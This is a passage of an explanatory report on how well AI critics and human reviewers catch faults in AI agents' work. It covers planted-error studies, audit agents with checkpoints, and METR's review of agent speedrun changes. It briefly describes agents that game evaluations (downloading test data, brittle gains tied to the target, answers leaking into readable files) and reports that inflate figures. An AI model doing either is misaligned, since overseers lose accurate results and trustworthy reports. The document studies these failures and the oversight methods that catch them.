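Many reviewers will read only the report. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had 11 AI systems review the papers. Some of the systems were the same model with different settings. The best system, GPT-5.5, caught 71 errors, and the worst caught 30. Together the systems caught 93.

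For all seven errors that every system missed, Litvak had deleted something from the paper instead of inserting a mistake. In one case, he removed the details of the study's advance registration and a statement that the researchers had reported all their measures. Without these, a reader can't rule out that the researchers tried many analyses and published the best one.

An agent's report on a model can have the same gap if it doesn't mention how many models the agent tried. One remedy is a form with a box for each fact the report should contain, since an empty box is easier to notice than a missing sentence. Kapoor and Narayanan's 21 questions about leakage are a form of this kind.

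Litvak did not measure false alarms, which could create a lot of work for reviewers. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments, or about 51 per paper, and caught about seven planted errors in each paper. Some of the other comments may identify real flaws in the original papers, but somebody would have to check them. The 11 systems made 3,641 comments in total, so a reviewer using all 11 would have about 364 comments to read per paper before removing duplicates.

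When people filter comments by how many critics agree, that agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), a survey, cites a study in which nine AI judges shared so many errors that they amounted to about two independent votes. For comparison, the survey reports a trial in which 522 human peer reviewers found an average of 2.6 out of nine major errors.

AI critics differ widely in how many errors they find. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) planted 180 errors in machine-learning papers. The two best systems found 84.4% of the errors in a category of general problems, while two open-weight reviewers tuned for machine-learning papers found less than 3% of all the errors. A company should therefore test an AI critic on a few errors it has planted itself before adding the critic to its process.

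Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026), in *Tampered ML*, came closer to testing whether AI critics notice a wrong objective. They took experiment plans from published machine-learning papers and introduced a flaw into each by changing about 2% of the text. Some altered plans had a metric that did not match the claim, and others had data leakage. They then asked language models to choose the sounder of the original and altered versions. The models saw each pair twice, once in each order, and had to be right both times, which random guessing would achieve 25% of the time.

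Claude Opus 5 succeeded on 77.9% of the pairs. The researchers made the test hard by removing pairs that a panel of models found easy. They estimate from a sample that people checked that 86% of the pairs are valid, so some of the models' errors may be faults in the benchmark.

The order of the two plans affected the answers. Claude Opus 4.6 was right in about 66% of single comparisons but was right in both orders for only 43% of the pairs. Anyone who uses a model to compare two plans can ask again with the order reversed and treat a changed answer as doubtful.

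One model wrongly chose a plan with a leak because the plan openly disclosed it, and another wrongly chose a flawed plan because it followed common practice. An agent's report can easily have both qualities, and many reports in BaitBench openly described their shortcuts.

AI critics are better at finding faults in code and data. In *Jagged AI in Scientific Peer Review* (2026), an AI reviewer noticed data in reverse chronological order and an analysis that assumed 365 trading days a year when the market had about 252. Human reviewers of the same projects had not raised these problems. METR gives a similar example from the NanoGPT speedrun, where an agent discovered that the compiled code was not applying a setting. The human contributors had missed this for months.

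The survey of agent swarms reports that agents reviewing 72 student projects reliably caught problems in the code and data but missed problems of interpretation and context. Whether a metric suits its purpose depends largely on context, so human reviewers can't leave that judgement to an AI critic.

### Where human checks break down

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people who knew Python to complete six small programming tasks with an AI agent but without such aids. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, failed the automatic checks in two, and had a silent fault in the other two, meaning it was wrong but passed the checks. The instructions had warned that the checks covered only basic functions.

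A silent fault is similar to a wrong objective because both can be hidden by a good result. In one task, the agent had to add up a customer's charges, and its code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Running the supplied example again would not reveal the fault, but a reviewer could find it by entering a charge and an equal refund, which should leave a balance of zero.

Participants fixed 10 of 36 silent faults (28%) in the first round and 18 of 35 (51%) in the second. Between the rounds, they had learned how their first three solutions did. Practice may explain part of the improvement. Dissanayake and colleagues also traced how far people got each time:

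| Step reached | Tasks, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Checked something beyond the required tests | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that could reveal the fault | 35 |
| Recognised the fault | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more faults in other ways, such as reading the code. In all, they noticed the fault in about 45% of the tasks and fixed it in 39%.

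Most failures therefore came from checking the wrong thing, and very few from not checking at all. In 23 tasks, people did only general checks, such as running the example again or asking the agent to check its code. A message telling reviewers to be careful would probably lead to more of these general checks. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest showing reviewers which requirements the automatic checks had not tested, though they did not try this. In the bank example, this might show that nobody had tested the model on customers from a later month.

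Participants were usually confident even when the fault remained, rating their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of those 43 tasks. Time was a better guide. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on faults they fixed and 5.8 on those they didn't, although fixing a fault takes longer than missing it. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the faults and beginners 17%, but there were only seven advanced programmers and six beginners. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

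A visible failure may make people more alert, but only briefly. People fixed 12 of 24 silent faults that came straight after a task with a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Those 11 cases came from only six people, so this is weak evidence. If the effect holds up, reviewers will be least alert with a reliable agent, because its occasional faults come after long runs of good work.

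### Displays and records of the agent's work

One obvious way to help reviewers is to show them more clearly what the agent did. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three user studies with an agent that operates a computer. People missed small but important errors when they saw the usual long list of steps with summaries. The researchers then designed a display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it and became more confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve. This is a warning for designers, because the display contained information that should have helped, and users would probably have said that it did.

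*From Watching to Steering* (2026) compared a graphical view of an agent's steps with the tool's ordinary text output. Twenty people used one or the other to answer ten multiple-choice questions about logs from real coding sessions. The paper reports that people answered more accurately and more quickly with the graphical view. But the questions were about what the agent had done, where an error was or what had caused it, so participants did not have to begin by suspecting that something was wrong, as a reviewer does at work.

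Reviewers who can't read code may need a description in plain language. *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code* (2025) tested such descriptions with business users checking data analyses, but its surveys were too small to show whether the format made a difference.

The closest experiment to reviewing an AutoML agent is a small one by Queen and colleagues. They took the agent's work on the protein model, produced a research paper about it and planted errors that misrepresented the results. Eight people then had an hour to find errors. Four had the paper and the code. The other four also had a record of every step, saved at a series of checkpoints, and an "audit agent" that could search this record, answer questions and repeat analyses.

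| | Paper and code | With audit agent and checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
| Errors reported per person | 5.25 | 8.25 |
| Planted errors found per person | 0.25 | 3.50 |
| Reports that matched a planted error | 1 of 21 | 14 of 33 |

The four people with only the paper and code found one planted error between them. Many reviewers get access to the code, but it was almost no help to this group in an hour. The difference between the groups is large, but its size is very uncertain because each group had only four people. Some of the unmatched reports may have been real errors that the researchers had not planted, so 19 of 33 is not a false-alarm rate.

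We also can't tell how much the people contributed and how much they just passed on what the audit agent found. But in at least one session, the agent reported a numerical error and withdrew the objection after the human reviewer pointed to a figure that supported the paper.

Another test by Queen and colleagues suggests that the organisation of the record matters. They took 50 claims from the final report of each of three agents and exaggerated 25 of them. An AI auditor then looked for the false claims. With DiscoveryAgent's checkpoints, the auditor reached an F1 of 0.965. It scored lower with the other two agents' logs, and between 0.135 and 0.315 without any log.

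These F1 scores are not comparable with those from HackBench. Half the claims here were false, so an auditor that flagged every claim would score 0.67, whereas one that flagged every command in a typical HackBench log would score about 0.01.

The errors that the auditor missed show that a good record should state figures directly and keep related evidence together. In one log, a summary pointed to another file instead of giving a figure, and only three of six audits noticed that the report had raised this figure from 44.3% to 58.7%. In another, all three audits failed to notice that the report didn't warn readers that the agent had used the same validation data to choose and evaluate its model. The evidence was in the log but scattered across separate experiments. Omitting this warning would matter in almost any AutoML project.

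Checkpoints also make repairs easier. When an audit showed that the protein agent had downloaded the test data, Queen and colleagues could identify the round in which this happened. They went back to the checkpoint before it, blocked the download and continued, keeping the first five rounds of work.

*Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do research, warns that a record of the agent's steps makes auditing easier but may not match what actually ran. Software outside the agent's control should therefore write the record, for the same reason that METR kept the timer away from its agents.

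Reviewers still need to know the subject. In another DiscoveryAgent project, an audit found that the agent had treated genes as related whenever their names began with the same letters, such as CD. The code worked as designed, so spotting the mistake required knowing that a shared prefix is weak evidence that two genes are related.

### Direction before and during the run

People can also improve the result by giving better directions, which leaves fewer faults for a reviewer to find. Li and colleagues tested this in a second experiment, AutoBenchmark, in which an agent had to design a difficult but fair benchmark for other AI agents. That goal is hard to express as a metric. The table gives three models' scores on a benchmark about judging authors' replies to reviewers. Lower scores mean a harder benchmark.

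| Human direction | Muse Spark | Muse Glimmer | Nemotron |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 84 | 80 |
| One sentence | 84.4 | 83.7 | 81 |
| Detailed brief and selected sources | 43.5 | 51.2 | 39.1 |

Stating the intent in one sentence made little difference on this benchmark but lowered scores by up to 13.8 points on another. Detailed direction lowered scores by 28 to 46.5 points across the two benchmarks and three models.

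These numbers come from very few runs. The top row is a single run, which served as the comparison for both benchmarks, and each score is an average over only ten tasks. The agent also chose its own subject in that run, which may explain part of the difference. The comparison between one sentence and a detailed brief is fairer because the subject was the same, but the brief came with a selection of sources, and we can't separate their effects. Claude Opus 5, a stronger model that took no part in the design process, also scored lower on the detailed versions, falling from 83.1 to 65.9 on one benchmark and from 90.7 to 84.4 on the other.

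A low score could also mean that the tasks were broken or impossible, so an AI judge checked each version for faults. In one version, it found that the answers had leaked into files that the models could read, and the resulting high scores looked just like those of an easy benchmark. It also rejected the hardest version so far because the tasks were not feasible. The judge and the agent were the same model, though, so they may have shared some blind spots.

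Directions during the run also helped. When work on a third benchmark stalled, Li and colleagues split the run in two and gave one half three instructions, including to use complete files instead of excerpts and to set a job that takes several hours. Muse Spark's score fell further in the half with instructions, to 64.2, compared with 88.1 in the other. This is one split of one run, but the result agrees with the racing-game experiment, where a person's comments after each round kept an automated search closer to its goal.

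The estimated benefit was smaller in the protein project. When an expert chose the direction of each round, the final model's predictions had a median correlation of 0.551 with the measured effects, compared with 0.531 when the agent worked alone. The expert-guided model did better on 134 of 217 datasets. This comparison, too, is based on only one run of each approach.

### Separating real gains from brittle ones

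Even after METR had re-run the NanoGPT results, it couldn't tell from the times alone which improvements were worth having. It reduced the work of each of the two best agents to five main changes, with an estimated gain for each, and asked the contest's maintainer which of them he would accept. These are some of the verdicts:

| Change | Estimated gain | Maintainer's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Load the training data more efficiently | 0.4% | Accept, good |
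| Shorten the training schedule and rebalance its stages | 0.6–0.8% | Accept, good |
| Use a shorter attention window in the last stage | about 0.6% | Accept, but less general |
| Stop updating part of the model just before it reaches the target | 0.5% | Reject, brittle |
| Keep training past the schedule's end until the model hits the target | 0.55% | Reject, brittle |

The maintainer would have accepted seven of the ten changes, though with reservations about four because they were less general. But METR estimates that the acceptable changes produced only about 60% of Claude Opus 4.8's speedup and 50% of GPT-5.5's, or gains of roughly 0.9% and 0.5%.

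The brittle changes did make training faster, so re-running the training would not have exposed them. They relied on the exact target that the contest had set and would probably be of little use elsewhere. The maintainer could see this because he knew that the contest is partly meant to find techniques that help train other models. He judged two runs, and METR did not ask a second expert to review them.

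The format probably helped as well. GPT-5.5 had produced about 650 variants, mostly small adjustments to settings, but the maintainer had to consider only five changes. He could also reject one and keep the others, which he couldn't have done with only a final score. An AutoML tool could give the bank's marketing manager a similar list of the few steps that raised the score most. If most of the gain came from adding the length of the sales call, she could reject that step without knowing anything about the algorithm.
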